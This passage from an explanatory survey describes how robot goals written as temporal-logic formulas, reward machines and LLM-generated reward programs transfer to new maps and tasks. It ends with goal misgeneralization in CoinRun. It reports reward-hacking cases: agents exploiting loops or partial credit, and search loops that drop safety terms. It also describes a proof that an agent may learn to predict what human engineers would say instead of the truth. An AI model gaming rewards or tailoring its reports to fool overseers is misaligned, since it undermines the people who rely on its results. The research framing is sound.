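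A designer could add a fallback, such as "eventually cup in sink", that only breaks ties between plans with the same chance of satisfying the main formula. Alur and colleagues mention existing work on ranked goals of this kind. In the doorway kitchen, the robot would then deliver the cup, although it would need a further rule to limit its steps on the rug. The fallback would also favour a1 when p is 1. But when p is 0.99, the robot would still choose a2, because any increase in the chance of satisfying the main formula outweighs the fallback. To choose a1 there, the robot would need a value for a 1% chance of a clean run relative to a certain delivery, and neither formula provides one.

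## What can be reused when a symbolic goal meets a new task or map?

A robot can reuse a formula unchanged on a new map, and it can often satisfy a new formula by recombining skills it learned for old ones. Both depend on the symbols still referring to the right objects and places. If the robot's detector no longer recognises rugs, a formula for avoiding rugs won't keep it off them.

Suppose a robot has learned to satisfy "not on rug until cup in sink". In another kitchen, the formula is the same but the map is new. If someone asks for "not on rug until plate in dishwasher", the formula is new, but the robot may still be able to reuse its ways of avoiding the rug. If the rug is of a kind the robot has never seen, it has to apply an old symbol to a new object. Most experiments test one or two of these changes and hold the rest fixed.

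### From a formula to an automaton

An automaton tracks a robot's progress on a formula by moving between a few states as propositions become true. For example, the formula "not on rug until (cup in gripper and (not on rug until cup in sink))" requires the robot to fetch the cup and then deliver it to the sink without touching the rug, and its automaton has four states.

| State | What remains of the formula | Robot touches the rug | Robot makes progress |
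|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | All of it | Go to Failed | Cup in gripper: go to Deliver |
| Deliver | Not on rug until cup in sink | Go to Failed | Cup in sink: go to Done |
| Done | Nothing | Stay | – |
| Failed | No run can satisfy it now | Stay | – |

The robot needs only its position and the automaton's state to choose its next action. The table doesn't include the layout, so the same automaton works in any kitchen, although the policy may not.

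The automaton also has no transition for dropping the cup. If the cup slips, the state remains Deliver, which is correct because the robot can pick the cup up again. But a skill learned for that state may work only if the gripper is holding the cup.

### Rewards for transitions

A reward machine is an automaton that also gives a reward on each transition, such as 0.1 for picking up the cup and 1 for putting it in the sink. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had language models write reward machines from a description and a picture of the task. One of these machines gives an agent 0.1 for picking up a key and takes 0.1 away for dropping it, so the agent can't build up reward by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. The language model's first version didn't account for dropping the key, and a person had to point that out.

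The model also writes code that detects events in the simulator, and it writes a short instruction for each state, such as "pick up a blue key". The agent's policy receives the current instruction as a list of numbers. Similar instructions have similar numbers, so the policy can reuse what it learned for one key when it needs another.

In a Minecraft-like world whose map changed every episode, an agent with a machine learned to collect wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. An agent rewarded only for the diamond made almost no progress. To test transfer to a new task, Creus Castanver and colleagues trained an agent on two tasks and then gave it a machine for a third, made up of familiar subgoals. The agent solved the third task without further training. This demonstration shows that such transfer is possible but doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

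People had to correct the machines in three of the seven task groups. In the robot-arm tasks, the original rewards could leave the agent stuck grasping an object without moving it. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote all the machines that needed correcting, so newer models may need less help.

Intermediate rewards can also change what the agent should do. Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that their rewards preserve the best policy if no loop gives a net positive reward and the final reward is larger than everything before it. These conditions aren't enough when actions have random effects. Suppose the agent receives 0.1 for getting a cup and 1 for delivering it. One plan always gets the cup and delivers it 85% of the time, for an average reward of 0.1 + 0.85 = 0.95. Another gets and delivers the cup 86% of the time and otherwise never reaches it, for an average of 0.86 × 1.1 = 0.946. The first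 plan has the higher average reward, although the second is more likely to succeed.

A machine may also depend on assumptions about the map. One that rewards getting a key, opening a door and reaching the goal is designed for a map where the door is locked. If the door is open on a new map, the agent still earns 0.1 for fetching a key it doesn't need. The formula "eventually at goal" applies whether or not the door is locked.

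### Chaining old skills for a new formula

Liu, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *LTL-Transfer*, developed an algorithm that satisfies new formulas without further training by reusing parts of old policies:

1. Learn a policy for each training formula, with a separate part for each automaton state.
2. Run each part from every position on the map, and record which transitions it triggers and how often.
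3. Store the results as skills. Each skill has a condition that holds while it runs, such as "not on rug", and one that holds when it ends, such as "cup in gripper".
4. Build the automaton for the new formula, and delete every transition that no skill matches.
5. Find the remaining paths to success, and run the matching skill that is most likely to work from the current position.
6. If the skill makes no progress, discard it and try the next. If none is left, stop and report failure.

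The matching rule has two versions. The strict version requires everything that a skill's conditions allow to fit the new transition. The relaxed version requires only some of it to fit, but still rejects a skill if its conditions would allow the new formula to fail permanently.

Suppose a robot has learned "eventually axe" and "eventually wood" as separate skills. It can chain them to collect an axe and then wood. If the new formula also forbids touching wood before the axe, the robot doesn't start, because the axe skill's conditions don't rule out walking through wood on the way. It wouldn't start even if its learned route avoided wood, because the algorithm compares conditions, not routes.

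Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on grids of 19 by 19 cells with nine types of object. They used five sets of 100 test formulas:

- **No order:** visit several objects in any order.
- **Soft order:** visit b at least once after a, though earlier visits to b are allowed.
- **Strictly soft order:** the same, but a and b can't both count at the same step.
- **Hard order:** never visit b before a.
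- **Mixed:** a combination of these.

After training on 50 formulas, the agent satisfied more than 90% of the 500 test formulas and never violated a constraint. With the relaxed rule, it succeeded almost every time on the first three sets, where no mistake is fatal, and less often on the other two. LTL2Action, a neural network that reads the whole formula, violated constraints about as often as an agent acting at random, but it had trained on the same 50 formulas, and networks of this kind usually need far more.

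The safety record depends on predictable movement, because the matching rules check how a skill is supposed to end but not the other ways it sometimes ends. On a slippery floor, a skill that normally takes the agent to the cup could occasionally send it sliding onto the rug and still pass the check.

The skills are also specific to one map. Step 2 measures what each policy does from each position, so if someone moves the sink, the robot has to repeat that step and probably relearn the policy.

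The researchers also tried the algorithm on a four-legged robot with an arm, in a room divided into 25 cells. The robot had learned two tasks in simulation: fetching a book before going to desk A, and fetching juice before going to desk B. It then completed eight new deliveries, such as taking both items to the same desk, and correctly refused two others. One of the refused tasks required it to reach the book without touching the juice or either desk, but its book skill guaranteed only that it would avoid desk A.

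### One subgoal at a time

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) trains a single policy that works on many maps. Each subgoal specifies something to reach and a set of things to avoid, and the policy trains on sequences of random subgoals in layouts that change every episode. Given a new formula, the method builds the automaton, lists the subgoals that would bring the agent closer to success, and pursues the one with the best balance of progress and safety. It then repeats this from the next automaton state.

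Earlier methods usually gave the policy the whole remaining formula or a sequence of subgoals, so a formula longer than any in training was unfamiliar input. In Guo and colleagues' method, a longer formula only adds more subgoals of a familiar kind. Earlier methods also penalized violations with a negative reward, which an agent may incur if doing so speeds its progress. Guo and colleagues' policy instead learns a separate estimate of the worst violation ahead and treats avoiding it as a constraint.

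The method also simplifies what the policy observes. In one test environment, a robot senses the distance to the nearest zone of each colour in every direction. The method reduces these readings to two sets, the distances to the zone the robot has to reach and the distances to the nearest zone it has to avoid. The policy never receives the colours themselves, so it can't depend on them.

The table gives average success rates on formulas that none of the methods had trained on. DeepLTL gives its policy a sequence of subgoals, and RAD-embeddings gives its policy a compressed version of the automaton. The harder formulas have longer sequences and more things to avoid.

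| Environment and formulas | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | RAD-embeddings | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter grid, easier | 62% | 87% | 90% | 98% |
| Letter grid, harder | 24% | 76% | 82% | 95% |
| Coloured zones, easier | 57% | 91% | 94% | 99% |
| Coloured zones, harder | 12% | 87% | 70% | 98% |

The success rate also stayed high with up to 12 subgoals in a row. On endless tasks, the method was safer than competing methods. When the robot had to keep visiting blue and green zones without ever touching yellow or magenta ones, it touched a forbidden zone in 7% of runs, compared with 39% for DeepLTL.

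The policy handled new symbols too. It had trained with four colours, and its success rate was 96% on formulas that used those four, 94% with six colours, 91% with eight and 93% with ten. This works only if the robot senses the new colours the same way as the old ones. Guo and colleagues note that handling propositions about something else, such as the robot's speed, is still an open problem.

Pursuing one subgoal at a time can lead the robot into a dead end. Suppose the robot must get either of two cups and then go to the sink, and the nearer cup is behind a door that locks once the robot is through. The method may choose that cup because it doesn't account for how the robot will reach the sink afterwards. It can recover when a subgoal is impossible, because the robot switches to an alternative if a subgoal takes much longer than subgoals took in training. In one test, the robot could either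 look for an overlap between a blue and a green zone or go to a magenta one. The blue and green zones didn't overlap, so the robot usually got stuck with the other methods, but with this one it switched to the magenta zone.

### Matching words to places

All these methods for chaining skills start with a formula whose symbols already have a fixed meaning. With a spoken command such as "go to the store on Main Street, but only after the bank", a system must first connect the words to the right places. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* presents Lang2LTL, a 2023 system that keeps knowledge of the place separate from knowledge of the language.

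1. A language model picks out the phrases that refer to places, "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. The system compares the meaning of each phrase with the entries in a map database, and chooses the closest match, such as a branch of Walmart and a branch of Chase.
3. It replaces the phrases with letters, and a language model translates "go to A, but only after B" into "eventually A, and not A until B".
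4. It puts the places back into the formula.

Only the second step uses the map, so the system can work in another city without retraining. In tests on 21 cities, it picked out the phrases with 98.0% accuracy and matched them to places with 98.2% accuracy. A robot also used it to follow 52 different commands in two indoor spaces, given a labelled map of each.

Lang2LTL had more trouble with unfamiliar language than with unfamiliar places. It was right only 49.4% of the time on an earlier dataset of city commands that it hadn't trained on, though a system trained on that dataset was right only 45.9% of the time. Lang2LTL's accuracy also fell for formulas with a new structure. Newer language models would probably translate better, but someone would still have to supply the map.

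Another weakness of the matching step is that it always returns the closest entry, even if the right place isn't on the map. If the speaker mentions a rug and the map lists only a doormat, the formula will refer to the doormat.

### Learning symbols from images

A robot may have only a camera and no labelled map. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) trained a policy together with a "grounder", a network that predicts which symbol is true in each image. The images had no labels, but the agent was given the formula for each training task. Its only feedback was a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula, −1 for making success impossible, and 0 otherwise.

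For each image, the grounder gives a probability for every symbol. The method uses these probabilities to calculate how likely each automaton state is at each step, then predicts the reward from that. If the prediction is wrong, training adjusts the grounder. For example, if a run under "no lava until door" ends with −1, the last image probably shows lava.

A single task can leave the meaning of the symbols ambiguous. If the only task is to visit a cup and a plate in either order, swapping the two labels doesn't change the predicted rewards. A second task that requires visiting the plate first would show which label is which. Pannacci and colleagues used 10,000 training formulas, which also compensated for how rarely the agent received a reward.

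They then tested the agent on new map layouts with more complex formulas than those in training. The scores below are average rewards, out of a maximum of 1. In the ordered tasks, the agent carries out several sequences of visits, and in the avoidance tasks it must also stay away from something throughout.

| Environment and test | Learned symbols | Correct symbols supplied | Earlier method without labels |
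|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, ordered tasks, longer sequences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Grid, avoidance tasks, longer sequences | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| Coloured zones, ordered tasks, more sequences | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |
| Coloured zones, avoidance tasks, more sequences | −0.185 | −0.152 | −0.299 |

In most cases, learning the symbols instead of being given them lowered performance little or not at all. In the last row, the grounder was more than 95% accurate and supplying the correct symbols hardly helped, so the problem was the policy, which had failed to learn the avoidance tasks even in training.

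The experiment made grounding easier than it would be in a home. Exactly one symbol was true at each step, every symbol described where the agent was, and the objects looked the same in training and testing. The rewards also had to be based on whether the agent had actually satisfied the formula, and the robot may get no such feedback in a new kitchen with an unfamiliar rug.

Taken together, the tests cover many new formulas and layouts, but the dynamics never change between training and testing.

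| Test | What was new | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, grid | Formula | Map, dynamics, correct symbols |
| Creus Castanver and colleagues, third task | Combination of subgoals | Types of subgoal, dynamics |
| Guo and colleagues | Formula, layout, extra colours | Dynamics, type of sensor, correct symbols |
| Pannacci and colleagues | Formula, layout | Dynamics, set of symbols, appearance of objects |

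### What a robot's sensors can express

Even a perfect detector can't detect what the robot's sensors don't register. Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, compared formulas about the robot's true state, its actions and sensor readings, and its beliefs (the set of states it can't rule out). The same written formula, "on rug", can mean that the robot is on the rug, that its floor sensor reads "rug", or that it can't rule out being on the rug.

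They give the example of a robot in a corridor of ten cells that could start in any of them and has no sensor. "Visit the far left" is easy to write as a formula about true states, but no formula about the robot's actions can express it, because whether the same actions satisfy the goal depends on where the robot starts. If it starts in the leftmost cell and moves right, it has already visited the far left, but if it starts one cell over and takes the same actions, it may never do so. Moving left nine times guarantees that the robot reaches the far left, but requiring those moves is stricter than what the speaker asked for.

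Sakçak and colleagues prove that any task one can specify through beliefs can also be specified through actions and readings, since the robot works out its beliefs from those. They also state that if a task can be expressed both by a formula about true states and by a formula about actions and readings, then a formula about beliefs can express it too. This second claim isn't true in general.

The earlier robot with two rooms and two buttons is a counterexample if it has no sensor and doesn't know where it starts. "Change rooms on the first step" can be expressed in rooms (kitchen then hall, or hall then kitchen) or in actions (press B first). But whichever button the robot presses, it can never rule out either room, so its beliefs are the same whether or not it changed rooms. The proof fails because it combines the states of one run with the actions of another, and that combination may be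 impossible.

One robot may therefore be able to check a formula that another cannot, even in the same kitchen. A better sensor can fix this. Sakçak and colleagues show that, for a task such as "keep returning to the goal", a sensor that detects the goal makes all three kinds of formula possible.

### When the detector labels the wrong object

Suppose a robot learned to detect "rug" in a kitchen where the only rug was dark red. In the new kitchen, the rug is grey, and there are dark red tiles by the stove. The robot is carrying the cup and has to satisfy "not on rug until cup in sink". Its skill is to reach the sink while avoiding whatever the detector labels as rug. The direct route crosses the red tiles, so the robot goes around them and crosses the real rug.

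| Steps | Under the robot | Detector's label | State the robot records | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Bare floor | Not rug | Deliver | Deliver |
| 5–6 | Grey rug | Not rug | Deliver | Failed |
| 7, cup in sink | Bare floor | Not rug | Done | Failed |

The formula expresses what the speaker meant, and the skill worked as trained. The robot walked on the rug only because it was avoiding the tiles, but it recorded a success with no violations. A stricter formula or more practice with the same detector wouldn't help.

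False alarms cause the opposite problem. An automaton can't leave its Failed state, so a single false alarm makes the whole run count as a failure. If the detector has a 1% chance of mistaking bare floor for rug at each step, and the errors are independent, the robot will record about 18% of 20-step runs that stay off the rug as failures. With the earlier feature weights, one false alarm would subtract 5 points, and the robot would still earn points for delivering the cup.

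The robot could instead keep a probability for each automaton state while it acts. Pannacci and colleagues do this when training the grounder, but their agent acts on the single most likely symbol. If the detector gave a 30% chance that the grey patch was a rug, the robot could calculate a 30% risk of failure from crossing it, and take another route or ask. But if the detector wrongly gave a high probability that the patch was bare floor, the robot would still walk across it.

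## Do goals written as programs carry over?

A reward program carries over to a new environment if the things it refers to are still there and still indicate what the speaker wanted. Code can look up a sink by name and so still work after the sink moves, but its author can just as easily write in the sink's old position. Researchers have rarely tested reward code by reusing it unchanged in a new environment. The most direct test used a simulated human body and found moderate drops in performance on new terrain.

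### From an instruction to reward code

To write a reward function, a language model needs a description of what the code can read. *Text2Reward* (2023) gives the model a compact description of the environment along with the instruction. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) explains that an expert prepares this description as a set of Python classes. The expert therefore decides in advance whether the code can refer to a cup's contents, for example, or only its position. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained with the generated reward code did as well as or better than those trained with expert-written code.

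The details of this interface matter for reuse. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the code can read the agent's position, what it is carrying and a description of the latest event. The code also has a memory that lasts for one attempt, so it can limit a bonus to once per attempt, as a reward machine can. In other systems, the state is a list of numbers. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses one model to match each entry in the list to a name before another writes the reward. If a new robot's state has the same numbers in a different order, the old code may run without an error and reward the wrong thing.

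A planner or a learner then maximises the reward. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023) used a planner that works out movements while the robot acts. Text2Reward and Eureka (2023) used reinforcement learning to train a policy for each program.

### Two programs for one sink

Suppose the sink in the training kitchen is at (4, 2), measured in metres. A language model could write either of these programs for "take the cup to the sink":

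```
def by_place(world):
    return -distance(world.cup, (4.0, 2.0))

def by_name(world):
    return -distance(world.cup, world.find("sink"))
```

In that kitchen, both programs give the same reward for every cup position, so no test there can distinguish them. Now suppose a builder moves the sink to (1, 2) and puts a hob in its old place.

| Kitchen | Cup's position | by_place | by_name |
|---|---|---|---|
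| Training | In the sink | 0 | 0 |
| Training | 3 metres from the sink | −3 | −3 |
| New | In the sink | −3 | 0 |
| New | On the hob | 0 | −3 |

Re-optimising doesn't help the first program. A better planner only puts the cup on the hob more reliably.

The second program has its own assumptions. It needs a detector that recognises the new sink, and it doesn't specify which sink to use if there are two. It also measures distance in a straight line, so if a counter is in the way, a planner that looks only a few steps ahead may leave the robot pressed against it, because going around would first take the cup further from the sink.

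The instruction names the sink, which is a reason to prefer the second program. A model that saw only demonstrations in the training kitchen would have less evidence for that choice, because the cup always ended up both in the sink and at (4, 2).

### Conditions that nobody asked for

Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, give an example in which a program contains much more than the request. Their system writes reward programs for simulated pool, using detectors for events such as collisions. The goal is to pot the 9-ball in the lower left pocket without touching a cushion. The program has five conditions:

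- The cue ball curves around the black ball.
- It hits the 9-ball after that.
- There is no rebound from a cushion.
- The 9-ball goes into the correct pocket.
- The cue ball finishes near a fixed point on the table.

Only the third and fourth conditions come from the request. Curving the shot makes sense if the black ball is in the way, but the program requires a curve in every scene. The reward is the average score across the five conditions, so this requirement could reverse the intended ranking. If the path to the 9-ball is clear, a player who pots it directly gets between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on where the cue ball stops. A player who curves the cue ball around the black ball, hits the 9-ball and leaves the cue ball in the right place, but misses the pocket, gets 0.8.

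Thresholds and units can also cause errors. Many candidate detectors for pool required the cue ball's speed to be above 0.2, which made their output nearly constant. In a physics puzzle recorded at uneven intervals, some detectors used the distance an object moved between two frames as its speed. A kitchen program that accepts a cup "within 0.3" of the sink allows 30 centimetres if the robot reports metres, but only 0.3 millimetres if it reports millimetres.

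Memery and Subr tested reward programs for 10 goals on 100 new pool scenes. The programs led to more successes than all-or-nothing rewards, regardless of how long the search for a good shot lasted. This is evidence that reward programs can work for new arrangements of the balls. But the game's rules and physics stayed the same, and the researchers trained separate detectors for each of their three environments. They state that they did not achieve transfer between environments.

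### Tuning the code to a score

Many systems rewrite the code until it produces a good policy. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, describe how Eureka does this:

1. A language model reads the task and the environment's code, and writes several reward functions.
2. A learner trains a policy on each function in a simulator.
3. A separate task score, such as distance walked, measures how good each policy is.
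4. The model receives the scores and training statistics, and writes new functions based on the best one.

The loop repeats and returns the program whose policy scored highest.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, write the aim of such a search as

best reward = the R that maximises F(π_R; E)

where E is the environment, π_R is the policy trained on reward R in that environment, and F is the task score. The formula contains only one environment. If two programs score equally well there, like the two sink programs, the loop has no reason to prefer the one that would work elsewhere.

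When scores differ, the loop may select the program that transfers worse. Suppose the simulated cup never spills. A program with a penalty for speed produces 30 deliveries an hour, and one without it produces 40. The loop keeps the second program, which would cause spills in a real kitchen. Ma and colleagues describe the same problem with robots, which can often score higher in simulation by overworking their motors or moving unnaturally. The loop therefore tends to select rewards with no safety terms.

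The weights also depend on the environment. MLREF builds rewards from reusable pieces of code and sets each piece's weight partly by how well its reward correlated with the task score during training. Changing the robot's body or the floor could change that correlation. MLREF scored 25.2% higher than earlier methods on locomotion and 6.6% higher on manipulation, but it reuses code only between rounds of one search, not between environments.

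### From the simulator to a real robot

DrEureka tries to correct this bias in two ways. It adds safety requirements, such as moving smoothly, to the instruction so that the model includes them in the reward. It also uses domain randomisation, which varies physical properties such as friction and the robot's mass during training. The system first changes one property at a time to find the values at which an initial policy still works. GPT-4 then uses these results to pick which properties to vary and by how much.

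The researchers trained policies for a four-legged robot in simulation and ran them on a real 5-metre track. The target speed was 2 metres per second.

| Training setup | Real speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka reward, no randomisation | 0 m/s | 0 m |
| DrEureka reward, no randomisation | 1.21 m/s | 4.17 m |
| Human-designed reward and randomisation | 1.32 m/s | 4.17 m |
| DrEureka reward and randomisation, average of 16 policies | 1.66 m/s | 4.64 m |
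| DrEureka reward and randomisation, best policy | 1.83 m/s | 5.00 m |

The first two rows suggest that the safety instructions made a large difference by themselves, since neither setup used randomisation. But the comparison includes only one reward program per method, and programs written from the same prompt can vary greatly. When Wang and colleagues trained agents to fetch a key and open a door, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between programs, compared with 0.3 between training runs.

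DrEureka also tests the transfer of a trained policy, which is narrower than reuse of a reward. The researchers moved the finished policy to the real robot without further training, so they never used the reward program to train in the new environment. Training there with the reward might have required more sensors, because forward speed is easy to compute in a simulator, but the robot's listed observations cover its joints and the direction of gravity.

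### Reusing the code unchanged

*Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test. Its system, MoVLR, controls a simulated human body with 700 muscle-tendon units. One model critiques videos of the body moving, and another rewrites the reward code. The researchers used rewards developed for walking on flat ground, unchanged, in three other settings, and a planner computed new movements in each. They compared how far the body walked in 10 seconds under these rewards with how far it walked under rewards refined in that setting.

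| New setting | Flat-ground reward | Reward refined there | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough ground | 2.41 m | 2.76 m | −13% |
| Slope | 1.99 m | 2.25 m | −12% |
| Weakened leg muscles | 5.12 m | 4.80 m | +7% |

The losses were probably small in part because the reward terms describe qualities such as height, balance and forward speed, which matter for walking almost anywhere. A term for reaching a particular point on the floor would have been less useful.

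The result with weakened muscles shows that refinement doesn't always find the best reward, since the flat-ground reward was available and did better. The 12% and 13% losses may therefore understate how much an ideal reward for each terrain would help. The researchers give no measure of variation for these comparisons. They also didn't test a copied policy, so the results don't show whether the code transferred better than a policy would have.

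Few tests from 2026 reuse reward code unchanged in a different environment. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) learns which physical quantities affect success across many tasks, then uses that knowledge to write a reward for a new task in one pass. The knowledge about rewards carries over, but the program is new each time. Writing a new program may be better than reusing an old one if it takes little effort, the original instruction is still available, and someone notices that the environment has changed.

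### GRACE: inferring code from demonstrations

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, combine reward programs with inverse reinforcement learning. Their method infers code from demonstrations and doesn't need a description of the task:

1. A language model examines expert runs and random runs, and writes a set of reward functions.
2. The method scores each function by how well it separates expert states from other states, using a formula based on AIRL's discriminator.
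3. The model receives the code of a promising function and examples that it scored badly, and writes a revised version.
4. The method keeps the best functions and repeats steps 2 and 3, typically for 100 rounds.
5. An agent trains on the best function. Its runs can serve as new negative examples for another search.

The experiments used 20 levels of BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, four simulated walking and running tasks, and three tasks in an Android clock app. In BabyAI, GRACE learned from eight expert runs per task. The researchers compared it with GAIL, which had 2,000, and with an agent trained on the true reward. These are some of the success rates:

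| BabyAI task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open a door in a given location | 39% | 40% | 100% |
| Open the door that matches the key (new level) | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Place an object between two others (new level) | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| Sort two balls by colour (new level) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One reward for many tasks | 95% | 31% | 92% |

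Agents trained with GRACE's reward sometimes did better than agents trained with the true reward, because GRACE's code gave them credit for getting closer to the goal, while the true reward came only at the end. The researchers designed the three new levels themselves, in case the language model had seen the standard ones in its training data. GRACE did poorly on all three, though two were also nearly impossible with the true reward.

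On three of the walking and running tasks, GRACE did about as well as or better than GAIL and AIRL. It did worse with the humanoid, scoring at most 5,921, while GAIL and AIRL both scored more than 6,500. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model had trouble with the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's state.

The paper's claims about generalisation are about new recordings of the same tasks. In BabyAI, each search used up to 16 runs, and the researchers tested the resulting reward on the rest of the about 1,000 expert and random runs from the same level. Accuracy reached 100% on every level, meaning every expert state scored higher than every negative one. BabyAI generates its layouts automatically, so the test runs probably included new object positions, but the rules and object coding were the same.

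It is also fairly easy to tell an expert from an agent acting at random. On the matching-door level, the reward had perfect accuracy, but agents trained on it succeeded less than half as often as those trained on the true reward. Some of the rewards for opening two doors ignored the required order. Some of those for sorting balls checked that the agent had picked up and dropped the balls, but not where it dropped them. The researchers note that adding a relevant failed run easily fixes such errors.

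The paper uses AIRL's formula "to ensure transferable rewards", but its version leaves out the separate shaping term that AIRL discards after training, and no test involves training an agent under changed dynamics. The language model also built a library of functions and reused them across tasks, but it did so during a single search.

### What GRACE's code assumes

Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that a small change can break a hard-coded assumption and make the whole reward fail, whereas a neural network often gets worse gradually. The programs in their paper contain several such assumptions.

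One BabyAI program has a table of six colours. If someone asks for "the pink ball", the program accepts a ball of any colour, because "pink" isn't in the table. If someone asks for a cup, which isn't in its table of objects, it stops with an error. The error is much safer, because somebody will notice it.

The same program gives 100 points when the target is directly in front of the agent, and otherwise 1/(1 + distance). An agent standing next to the ball but facing away therefore gets 0.5 points per step. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, doing this for a full attempt of 100 steps is worth about 48 points, less than facing the ball immediately. But if an attempt can last 224 steps or more, never facing the ball is worth over 100. (Even in 100 steps, the most profitable plan is to wait and turn at the last moment, which is worth about 138. The success rate wouldn't reveal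 the delay.)

The program for the clock app looks for English labels such as "Timer", so it may not work on a phone set to another language. It also looks for digits in the request and defaults to 60 seconds if it finds none. If the request were "set a timer for half an hour", the program would reward the agent for setting a one-minute timer.

### Human goals as programs

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, studied how people make up goals. Participants explored a simulation of a child's bedroom and invented games to play there, such as throwing balls into a bin. The researchers translated 98 of these games by hand into a small programming language. Each program describes how to play and score the game, and some also describe how to set it up or when it ends.

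The programs shared many parts. When the specific objects are ignored, the five most common structures made up 47.5% of all the structures used, although half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once. Changing one word could turn a game about balls into one about blocks. But people rarely combined objects and actions freely, and nobody proposed stacking balls, although they threw balls and stacked blocks.

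Davidson and colleagues then built a model that invents games. It scores each program on 89 features and learns to give human games higher scores than randomly altered versions of them. Some features estimate whether an action is possible, using recordings of people playing in the room. An evolutionary search looks for varied programs with high scores. In 892 evaluations, 100 people rated the model's games about the same as human ones when they had the same general features as a human game. They rated games of a type that no participant had invented as less human-like and less fun.

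These results show that a model can recombine parts of goals into new ones for the same room, but not that it can identify which goals make sense in another room. The researchers describe the model as "inherently coupled" to its environment and data. The rule "throw a ball into a bin" could work in a kitchen, but the bedroom recordings wouldn't show whether a ball fits in the kitchen bin.

Setup instructions like those in the games could make reuse safer. A game that needs the bin on the bed can make placing it there a step before play begins. A robot's reward program could list the objects and positions it depends on, and not run if any are missing. This would help only with the assumptions its author thought to list.

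### Can a reader fix the code first?

A person who reads `by_place` can notice the coordinates and replace them with `world.find("sink")`. Correcting the same mistake in a neural network would probably require more training data. A reader can also check what a program requires against what the speaker asked for. In the pool example, a comment states that the 9-ball must not touch a cushion, but the code beneath it doesn't specify a ball.

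Language models seem to write better reward code when they know which faults to look for. Wang and colleagues found two common faults in generated rewards: rewarding intermediate steps too heavily and misunderstanding what the interface provides. When a language model received a diagnosis and revised its code, success on one task rose from 31.2% to 86.7%. But in a fairer comparison, the model writing code in a single attempt also received a full description of the interface and a list of common faults. Across three models, including Claude Opus 5, and two tasks, none of the six differences between revising and writing once was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the list. Every test took place in the environment where the agent trained, so the list didn't need to cover faults that appear only in other environments.

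Some faults are hard to spot even in a familiar environment. Yang and colleagues describe a reward for opening scissors that was based on how open they were. The agent held them slightly open and kept collecting points. In another task, rewarding the speed at which a pot rises seemed sensible but made training fail. Such faults are even harder to spot in a new environment, because the reader has to imagine what will be different. For example, the 0.3-metre threshold looks harmless to someone who has only seen small sinks.

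Testing can catch failures that nobody foresaw. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that being able to revise code doesn't make a reward robust, and suggests searching automatically for counterexamples. A simulator that moved every object at random would expose the flaw in `by_place` even if nobody had thought about the sink. Someone would still need to define success in each altered kitchen. That is easy when the only sink moves, but if a kitchen has one sink for dishes and another for washing vegetables, the original instruction may not specify which to use.

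## Why can an agent trained on the right objective pursue another one?

An agent trained on the right objective can pursue another one because training only evaluates its actions in the training environments, where several goals may lead to the same actions. A reward program may correctly give a robot points when a cup is in the sink, but if the sink was always under the window in training, the robot may have learned to carry cups to the window. In a kitchen with the sink on another wall, it would then carry the cup skilfully to the window instead of the sink.

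### Competence without the right goal

Researchers distinguish goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal, from a loss of competence. A robot that steers around the counter and gently sets the cup down in the wrong place, under the window, is still competent, unlike one that keeps bumping into the counter.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define the fault with two rewards. R is the true reward and R′ is another one. An agent misgeneralizes if

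in the training environments: agent's policy ≈ best policy for R′ ≈ best policy for R

in the new environments: agent's policy ≈ best policy for R′, but not for R

In the first line, the two rewards lead to the same behaviour, so correct feedback there can't steer the agent towards R. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this point and gives the example of an agent trained to predict whether code is correct. Even if every training label is correct, the agent may learn to predict what a human engineer would say, which differs from the truth on code written to fool engineers.

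The definition needs some limit on R′, because one can invent a reward for any behaviour, even bumping into counters. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) compares two explanations of a run. The run may come from an agent heading for some location or from a "device", a fixed rule that picks an action based on what is directly ahead. In tests on scripted grid-world runs, the probability that a run came from an agent was 99.99% for runs that went efficiently to the goal's old position and 7% for runs that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

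In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add that the agent must still be able to do the intended task in the new environment, meaning that a little extra training or prompting would get it to do so. Otherwise they count the failure as a lack of capability.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues produced the best-known example with CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. They trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

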